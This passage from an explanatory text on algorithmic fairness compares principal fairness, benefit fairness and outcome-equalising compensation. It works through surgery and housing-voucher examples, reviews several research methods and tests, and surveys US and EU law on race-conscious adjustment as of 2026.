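women: ∫ from ½ to 1 of w · 2(1 − w) dw ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of w · 2(1 − w) dw = (1/6) / (1/3) = 1/2

The hospital's decisions therefore violate principal fairness by a wide margin. Among 900 men and 900 women, surgery could save 200 men and 100 women, but the hospital operates on 175 of those men and only 50 of those women. The men it could save are mostly very ill and far above the threshold for surgery. Many of the women it could save are only moderately ill, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from other moderately ill women who would not benefit from surgery.

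The table compares this rule with two others that also use 900 operations.

| Aim | Bar for men, women | Men, women treated | Savable men, women reached | Lives saved | Survival, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same severity, same treatment | 0.50, 0.50 | 75%, 25% | 88%, 50% | 225 | −7.2 points |
| Reach equal shares of savable patients | 0.65, 0.35 | 57%, 43% | 72%, 72% | 217 | −1.4 points |
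| Treat equal shares of men and women | 0.71, 0.29 | 50%, 50% | 65%, 79% | 209 | +1.1 points |

The middle rule leads to about eight more deaths, and it refuses a man with a severity of 0.5 while accepting a woman with the same severity. It still does not achieve full principal fairness, which also requires equal rates among patients who would survive either way and among those who would die either way.

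None of the three rules gives men and women the same survival rate. Without surgery, 43% of women and 37% of men would survive, but under the benefit-fair rule, 49% of women and 56% of men do. This reversal is partly due to an unusual feature of the example, in which sicker patients survive surgery more often than healthier ones. Still, it shows that a policy can satisfy benefit fairness and save the most lives while leaving the group that had the higher survival rate with the lower one.

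Plecko and Bareinboim argue that doctors cannot apply principal fairness because they never learn which patients surgery would save. Doctors have to act on expected benefit, and Plecko and Bareinboim prove that treating the patients with the highest expected benefit first is benefit-fair and maximises total survival. Imai and Jiang favour strata because they describe what a decision does to each person and, unlike recorded outcomes, are fixed before anyone decides. On their view, a rule that misses half the women it could save treats people who are alike differently, even if nobody intended it. The dispute is partly about whether "alike" means that people would respond to treatment in the same way or that the available information doesn't distinguish them.

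Benefit fairness can miss discrimination that reduces the benefit itself. If landlords' refusals mean that a voucher adds 25 points in S = 1 and 40 in S = 0, no two families in different groups have the same decision effect, so an agency could give every voucher to S = 0 and pass. Plecko and Bareinboim propose a stronger criterion, causal benefit fairness, which requires the decision-maker to first recalculate the benefit as it would be without the unfair influence. In the surgery example, women are less ill because regular screening catches their cancers earlier. If the hospital decides that this should not count against them, it compares each woman with the man at the same rank of severity, which leads to the table's last rule. For vouchers, the agency would use 40 points for everyone. It would then have to treat the groups equally, but at a common rate of 40% the outcome gap would still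 be −16.

### Can anyone check?

Even a perfect randomised trial does not reveal the principal strata. Suppose 50% of patients survive without surgery and 70% with it. Surgery may save 20% and kill nobody, or it may save 50% and kill 30%. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no amount of data is enough to tell such cases apart.

Imai and Jiang avoid this problem by assuming monotonicity, which means that the decision never makes anyone's outcome worse. Under this assumption, surgery saves exactly 20% of patients in the trial above. With ordinary records, they must also assume no unmeasured confounding. Monotonicity is a fairly safe assumption for vouchers, which rarely stop a family from finding a home, but it is doubtful for surgery, which sometimes kills people who would have lived without it.

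Without the confounding assumption, researchers can still calculate upper and lower limits, but these may be close together or far apart. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) compares Dutch pupils just above and just below a test score that lets their teacher recommend a harder secondary-school track. Among pupils who would complete the harder track whatever the teacher advised, reaching the score raised the share recommended for it by between 5.6 and 5.7 percentage points. Among pupils who would never complete it, the increase was between 7 and 90 points. These estimates compare sources of advice rather than groups of pupils, but a test of principal fairness needs the same kind of estimate for each group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes such a test for judges. It takes the largest difference between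 groups within a stratum and checks whether that difference shrinks when judges see a risk score.

Benefit fairness is easier to check. Plecko and Bareinboim applied it to 50,827 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, about a tenth of whom doctors put on ventilators. When they divided patients into ten groups by estimated benefit, women were less likely than men to get a ventilator in every group. This could indicate bias, but doctors see much more than the age, sex and three measures of illness used in the estimates.

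### Do causal criteria make things worse?

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that can admit a fixed share of applicants and wants both more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group. The paper proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that exactly satisfies counterfactual equalised odds or principal fairness produces fewer of both than some other policy within the same admissions limit. The same is true of ordinary equalised odds.

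The best policies set one bar for each group and admit the applicants above it. With two groups, the two bars are fixed once the college fills its places and equalises admission rates among applicants who would graduate. Admission rates among applicants who would not graduate are then equal only by coincidence. To make those rates equal too, the college has to turn away some strong applicants and admit weaker ones from the same group. Reversing those swaps would produce more graduates from the same number of places, and the college could give up some of those extra graduates to admit more disadvantaged students.

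The theorem also covers criteria based on changing a person's group. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if they had belonged to the other group, including any effects of that change. Path-specific fairness considers only chosen effects, such as the effect of race on test scores through schooling. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' example, both criteria force the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose the applicant with the best chance could have had any test score if their race were different. Their chance must then equal an average of the chances at every score, which is possible only if all the chances are the same. This no longer follows if race shifts everyone's score by a constant amount, because admission thresholds that differ between races by that amount then satisfy the criterion. Coston and colleagues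 separately object that a girl who is likely to fail because her teachers neglected girls needs a tutor, and such criteria might deny her one by treating her as if she had always been a boy.

Under the theorem, everyone who judges policies by graduates and diversity, however they weigh the two, would prefer another policy to a causally fair one. This does not mean that causal fairness leaves every group worse off, as people sometimes summarise it. Applicants from the advantaged group who gain places might not agree that another policy is better, nor would someone who values equal treatment for its own sake. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) includes that last view by counting fairness as an aim alongside the decision-maker's goals, so a policy can be efficient because it is fairer, even if it achieves less of everything else.

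The theorem also concerns exact equality. If the college tolerates a difference of a few points, two well-chosen bars may suffice, depending on the applicants. The theorem doesn't cover benefit fairness, which a single bar on expected benefit satisfies without any wasteful swaps. But in the surgery example, such a bar left women 7 points behind.

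## Can decisions be adjusted to equalise outcomes, and should they be?

If landlords are less willing to take families in group S = 1, the housing agency can compensate by giving that group more vouchers. Suppose the groups are the same size and there are vouchers for 40% of all families. In the basic example, 30% of families in S = 0 and 20% in S = 1 find a home without a voucher, and a voucher adds 40 percentage points in both groups. To make up the missing 10 points, S = 1 needs a voucher rate 25 points higher than S = 0. The two rates that average 40% are 27.5% and 52.5%:

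S = 0: 30 + 0.275 × 40 = 41%

S = 1: 20 + 0.525 × 40 = 41%

With equal voucher rates, 46% of families in S = 0 and 36% in S = 1 found homes, which also averages 41%. Compensation therefore does not reduce the total number of families housed in this case, but it moves some homes from one group to the other.

It does cost homes if a voucher adds only 25 points in S = 1. The voucher rates p₀ and p₁ then have to satisfy two equations:

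30 + 40p₀ = 20 + 25p₁

p₀ + p₁ = 0.8

The solution is about 15% for S = 0 and 65% for S = 1. The table compares this policy with two others that use the same number of vouchers.

| Aim | Vouchers in S = 0, S = 1 | Homes in S = 0, S = 1 | Homes, all families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most homes | 80%, 0% | 62%, 20% | 41% |
| Equal voucher rates | 40%, 40% | 46%, 30% | 38% |
| Equal outcomes | 15%, 65% | 36%, 36% | 36% |

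Among 1,000 families, going from equal voucher rates to equal outcomes houses about 31 more families in S = 1 and 49 fewer in S = 0. An objection to this net loss of 18 homes would also apply to equal voucher rates, which already house 30 fewer families than the top row. Few people would defend the top row, which gives the disadvantaged group no vouchers because landlords make its vouchers less useful.

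Sometimes no allocation can close the gap. If a voucher added only 8 points in S = 1, that group would reach 28% even if every family in it had one, while S = 0 would be at 30% with none. Having too few vouchers can also make equal outcomes impossible. When a voucher adds 25 points in S = 1, 40% of that group must receive one to match S = 0 with no vouchers, so the agency needs vouchers for at least 20% of all families.

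If every family gets a voucher, 70% of families in S = 0 and 45% in S = 1 find homes. The agency can equalise those rates only by withholding vouchers from most families in S = 0, which helps nobody. It faces this problem whenever it has vouchers for more than 69% of all families.

These calculations assume the agency knows how much a voucher helps each group, and that the effect stays the same when voucher rates change. If the agency's estimates of these effects are wrong because its records are biased, it will compensate by too much or too little, or compensate the wrong group.

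### Learning a correction from past decisions

A real file has dozens of features, so the agency can't simply solve two equations. Ravishankar and colleagues train a neural network to find a small, readable change to caseworkers' decisions that would equalise outcomes. They want managers to use the result to nudge caseworkers, who would still make the decisions.

The network takes in S and the other features X. In a small hidden layer, each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The weighted outputs of these nodes give the probability of a voucher. The voucher decision, S and X then give the probability of a home.

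Most of the hidden nodes model how caseworkers currently decide. A hypothetical caseworker who makes the desired decisions uses the same nodes plus one more. This extra node captures the whole difference between actual and desired decisions. Ravishankar and colleagues call this difference a "representational disparity" because they theorise that the two decision-makers see the same file differently.

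Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities, with these weights in the main experiments:

loss = 0.99 × outcome gap + 0.01 × size of correction + 1000 × decision error + 1000 × outcome error

The outcome gap is its absolute value under the desired decisions. The size of the correction is the sum of the absolute weights into and out of the extra node, plus its constant term. Penalising this sum pushes unnecessary weights to zero, which makes the correction easier to read. The decision error measures how badly the ordinary nodes predict past decisions, and the outcome error measures how badly they predict outcomes. Weighting both errors heavily stops the network from appearing to close the gap by modelling the caseworkers or the landlords inaccurately.

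This loss includes no term for the number of families housed or vouchers issued. Two corrections that both close the gap can therefore score equally well even if one houses far more families, and the network's corrections may require more vouchers than the agency has.

### What the theorems prove

The main theorem concerns a simple case in which the file contains only S, there is one extra node, the outcome depends only on the decision, and closing the gap matters far more than keeping the correction small. Suppose caseworkers grant vouchers to 50% of families with S = 0 and 30% of families with S = 1. The network uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for S = 0 and −0.85 for S = 1. To equalise the rates, the extra node must add 0.85 for families with S = 1 and nothing for the others.

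The amount it adds is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, while the penalty depends on their sum. Two positive numbers with a product of 0.85 have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best value for each weight is √0.85, about 0.92. Both groups then receive vouchers at a rate of 50%. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual method of training a network in small steps, reaches this solution if the weights start with suitable signs.

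A second theorem allows other features and several extra nodes, but requires S to be independent of X and the caseworkers' bias, measured in log-odds, to be the same for every file. Under these conditions, the best correction still uses a single node and depends only on S, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it. A third theorem covers the case where a small correction matters about as much as a small gap. The best solution may then not close the gap completely.

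All three theorems assume that the outcome does not depend on S once the decision is made, which makes b zero in the formula ac + b. Removing the attribute from the decision would then equalise outcomes too, so the theorems do not cover the situation that motivates the method.

The main theorem also implies that the minimal correction always acts on the group with code 1. If the agency had given that code to the advantaged group, the extra node would have subtracted 0.85 from that group's log-odds, and both groups would have had a voucher rate of 30%. The outcome gap is zero under either coding, so an arbitrary choice of code determines whether the disadvantaged group gains anything.

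### Tests on three datasets

Ravishankar and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets. German Credit contains 1,000 account holders labelled as good or bad credit risks. Adult, the income data used in earlier examples, has 45,222 usable records. Heritage Health has 184,308 records, and the task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital that year. The protected attribute is gender in Adult and age in the other two.

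None of these datasets records a decision followed by a separate outcome, so the experiments use the label as the human decision and generate an outcome from it. In four of the five cases, a favourable decision raises the chance of a good outcome by 60 percentage points in both groups. These cases differ in b, the bias that enters after the decision. In Case V, the outcome is the same as the decision.

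They compared their method with Zemel and colleagues' 2013 prototype method. These results for the Adult dataset are gaps in percentage points, regardless of which group is ahead. The gaps before any change follow from the experimental settings.

| Later bias in the generated outcome | Gap before | After the 2013 method | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case I: adds to the decision gap | 21.7 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
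| Case II: offsets half of it | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Case III: offsets all of it | 0.0 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Case IV: more than offsets it | 5.8 | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| Case V: none | 19.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The 2013 method makes the decision nearly independent of S, so the remaining gap is roughly the size of b. It therefore opened a gap in Case III, where the two biases had cancelled each other out. The new method changed almost nothing in that case, because no correction was needed.

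On Heritage Health, the new method left gaps of 0.3 points or less in every case. On German Credit, it left gaps of about 2 points, which Ravishankar and colleagues attribute to the small sample. The 2013 method did slightly better on both datasets in Case V, the only case without later bias.

They also say that changing decisions alone cannot close the whole gap in Adult's Case I, but it can under their own settings. A favourable decision there raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 100% for men and from 30% to 90% for women, so outcomes would be equal if women received favourable decisions about 17 points more often than men. The remaining 7-point gap is more likely due to a failure of training.

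The researchers generated the outcomes, so a decision had the same effect on everyone and no unrecorded factor influenced that effect. A housing agency would have neither advantage. The comparison also favours the new method because the 2013 method was not designed to equalise a later outcome.

Ravishankar and colleagues also report higher accuracy than the 2013 method in all 15 comparisons. They measure accuracy as agreement between the desired and observed decisions, so higher accuracy isn't necessarily better when the observed decisions are biased. The figures are also puzzling, because accuracy on Adult was 59% in Case III, where the method changed almost nothing, but 77% in Case V, where it made large changes.

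Those large changes mostly made men worse off. In nine of ten random splits of the Adult data in Case V, the method lowered men's chance of a favourable decision by about 20 points on average and left women's roughly unchanged. On German Credit, it lowered the favoured group's chances in five splits and raised the other group's in the remaining five.

The correction is at least easy to interpret. On the Adult dataset, the extra node put most weight on whether a person was a husband, because 45% of husbands had high incomes, compared with 9% of other men, whose rate was close to women's. In one split for Case II, being a husband lowered the log-odds by 0.70, enough to turn a 45% chance into 29%. A manager could explain to a caseworker that the correction offsets too much credit given to married men. The 2013 method would be harder to explain this way, because it raised some people's chances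 and lowered others' within the same group.

Nobody has yet tested such advice on caseworkers. Judges in Kentucky departed from the recommended bail terms more often for some defendants than for others, and caseworkers might follow corrections just as selectively.

### Choosing the best policy within a limit

Gultchin and colleagues use two networks to find the best policy under their moderation-breaking constraint. They first train one on past records to predict the result of each possible action. The second then chooses the actions, with a growing penalty whenever the group difference exceeds the limit ε. Its choices can go only a certain distance beyond the actions recorded for similar people, because the predictions become less reliable further out.

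The tests used partly simulated data about funding for New York schools and about a childcare programme for premature babies. Under a tighter limit, majority-white schools received less funding and white mothers' babies received fewer days of childcare, but average outcomes were still higher than under the original policy. Loosening the limit raised the average further, but most of the extra gain went to the advantaged group.

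### How much is equality worth?

Someone has to choose ε by judging how much of the average to give up. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) start from that judgement. They ask policymakers which results they value, including equality between groups, and then compute the policy that best achieves them. This approach is consequentialist, meaning it judges decisions by their results rather than by whether they follow a rule such as equal error rates.

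Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that wants to offer clients free rides to court. Clients who miss a hearing risk arrest and jail. The cheapest way to prevent missed hearings is to give rides to people who live near the courthouse, but the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. In a calculation based on the office's records, an $80,000 budget spent this way came to $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. The calculation assumes that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one attends.

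Chohlas-Wood and colleagues subtract a penalty for such differences:

utility = expected benefit − Σ λ × | average spending on the group − average spending overall |

The sum is over the groups, and λ is the weight the policymaker puts on equality. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the best policy within the budget. The penalty can apply to outcomes instead of spending.

Suppose the housing agency maximises the share of families housed minus λ times the outcome gap. If a voucher raises a family's chance of being housed by 40 points in S = 0 and 25 in S = 1, narrowing the gap by 1 point lowers the overall share by about 0.12 points. The agency should therefore equalise outcomes completely if λ is above about 0.12, and give all the vouchers to S = 0 if λ is below that. Equal voucher rates never beat both of these policies, so someone who prefers equal rates must value equal treatment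 for its own sake.

The choice is this stark only because every family in a group gains the same amount. When some families gain more than others, an agency can first move the vouchers whose transfer loses the fewest homes. Each further step towards equality then loses more homes, and the best policy may lie between the two extremes.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans about an imaginary county, half Black and half white, where Black residents live further from the courthouse. Most respondents would accept more missed hearings to give Black clients more rides. Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half of the rides to go to Black clients on average, though opinions varied widely within each party. The survey was small. It asked how to distribute rides, so it is evidence of support for more equal decisions but not of support for equal outcomes.

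Consequentialism alone does not settle whether decisions should be adjusted to equalise outcomes. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, consider it a powerful basis for criticising definitions of fairness, but not necessarily a practical way to choose actions. People are uncertain about the consequences, disagree about their value, and have no agreed way to add up gains and losses across people.

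### Compensation needs the attribute

An agency that compensates by group has to know which group each family belongs to, so it can't also remove S from everything the decision depends on. Rambachan and colleagues argue that a well-meaning planner shouldn't remove S from predictions. In their model, the planner trains the most accurate predictor she can, with group membership among its inputs. She then pursues equality only by setting a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group.

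They reach a different conclusion for employers who may be prejudiced. If a regulator can't see how an employer decides, every extra feature the employer may use is also a way to screen people out, so some restrictions make sense. If employers use algorithms and must disclose the data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can allow any feature that helps predict the outcome and require all employers with the same prediction function to apply the same rule. A caseworker cannot disclose her decision rule in this way, which is a reason to be more cautious about showing S to people than to programs.

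### Is compensation fair to the other group?

Supporters of compensation see it as correcting an injustice that happens after the agency gives out vouchers. The agency exists to house people, and a voucher does little for a family if landlords won't accept it. If the agency knows that landlords refuse families in S = 1 and still gives both groups the same number of vouchers, it lets landlords decide who benefits from public money.

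The main objection is that compensation treats similar families differently. In the example with unequal effects, a family in S = 0 has a 15% chance of a voucher and a family with an identical file in S = 1 has a 65% chance, even though the first family did not cause the landlords' behaviour. Group averages also hide individual circumstances. Some families in S = 1 would have found a willing landlord easily, and some in S = 0 are in desperate need.

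A supporter can reply that the two families would not be treated equally anyway, because one of them also faces a biased landlord. Both sides think similar families deserve similar treatment. They disagree about whether the agency should judge this by its own decision alone or by the whole process of getting a home.

In some cases the agency can avoid the conflict by compensating for the cause of the disadvantage instead of for group membership. In the earlier case, landlords care only about references from previous landlords, which 75% of families in S = 0 and 25% in S = 1 have. Without a voucher, 35% of families with a reference and 15% of those without one find homes. If the agency gives vouchers to 15% of the families with a reference and 65% of those without one, every family has a 41% chance of finding a home. This gives vouchers to 27.5% of families in S = 0 and 52.5% in S = 1, the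 same rates as in the first compensating policy, although the agency never looked at S. This doesn't work if landlords reject families because of their race, since no other feature then separates the families who need extra help from those who don't.

### Levelling down

Another objection is that a policy can equalise outcomes by making one group worse off without making anyone better off, which philosophers call levelling down. An agency with enough vouchers for everyone would level down if it withheld some from the S = 0 group to equalise the rates. The network's usual correction on the Adult data came close to this, because it lowered men's chances and barely changed women's.

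The compensating policy with vouchers for 40% of families is not pure levelling down, because it raises the rate of finding a home in S = 1 from 30% to 36%. The agency could avoid levelling down altogether by maximising the rate in whichever group is doing worse. With vouchers for 40% of families, it would then choose the same compensating policy. With enough vouchers for everyone, the gap would remain, because taking vouchers away from S = 0 would not help S = 1.

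How much levelling down matters depends on the outcome. Gultchin and colleagues point out that when the decision is whether to treat patients, it may be unclear why group differences in recovery should count at all, rather than just the number of lives saved. But people may judge a society to be worse if it becomes richer and its disparities in wealth grow. Housing is more like health, except in a tight market, where one family getting a home can mean that another misses out.

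### Dealing with the landlords instead

Critics of compensation can also argue that the agency should tackle the discrimination itself. If discrimination by landlords is the only cause of both disadvantages of S = 1, ending it would raise that group's chances of being housed to 30% without a voucher and 70% with one. Giving vouchers to 40% of each group would then house 46% of each, compared with 36% under compensation. These figures assume that housing more people in S = 1 doesn't leave fewer homes for S = 0, which may be false where flats are scarce.

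Some of the available measures don't require the agency to consider S. A longer deadline for everyone, for example, would help a group whose searches take longer, as Black and Hispanic recipients' searches did in Ellen and colleagues' study. Advocates can also sue landlords who refuse tenants because of their source of income. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), from an alliance of American fair-housing groups, includes such cases among its highlights.

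Chohlas-Wood and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own example. Clients who miss a hearing go to jail because judges issue warrants for their arrest. Discouraging judges from issuing these warrants might keep more people out of jail than free rides would, and would be simpler.

But an agency has less control over landlords or judges than over its own decisions, and the families applying this year can't wait for a court case. Compensation could serve as a temporary measure, as long as the agency keeps checking the outcomes. If it kept the rates of 15% and 65% after landlords had stopped discriminating, 56% of families in S = 1 would find homes, compared with 36% in S = 0.

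### What the law allows in late 2026

American law rarely allows compensation by race. A public agency that allocates benefits by race has to show that this is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that race-conscious university admissions failed this test. The tests for sex and age are less strict. Lenders used to have an explicit exception, the special purpose credit programme, which could reserve loans for a group whose members would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms. An April 2026 rule from the federal consumer-finance regulator bars these programmes from selecting people by race, colour, national origin or sex (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). For-profit lenders had to close or restructure such programmes by 21 July, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (*CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). One lawsuit challenged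 the rule in May (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) and another in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

The federal government has also been abandoning disparate-impact rules, which let people challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately harms one group without good reason. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ends disparate-impact liability under that act. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the Justice Department removed it from its civil-rights regulations in December 2025 and that the housing department proposed deleting its own rules in January 2026. The health department removed its provisions in July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). The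 Federal Trade Commission argues that disparate-impact cases effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Such claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015, but American agencies now have less legal reason to look for unequal effects and take a serious legal risk if they correct them by race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that adjusting by geography or socioeconomic status may be more acceptable.

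European Union law is more open to compensation. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers housing, allows member states to take measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice has set limits in cases about jobs for women. In 1995 it rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women, but in 1997 it accepted one that allowed exceptions after an individual assessment. By analogy, a voucher scheme that gave some weight to group membership while considering each family's circumstances would be easier to defend than fixed rates of 15% and 65%. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit, including bias monitoring and human oversight, according to the chapter from Stanford MSE 125. The duty to monitor does not itself permit an agency to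 favour one group to close a gap it finds.
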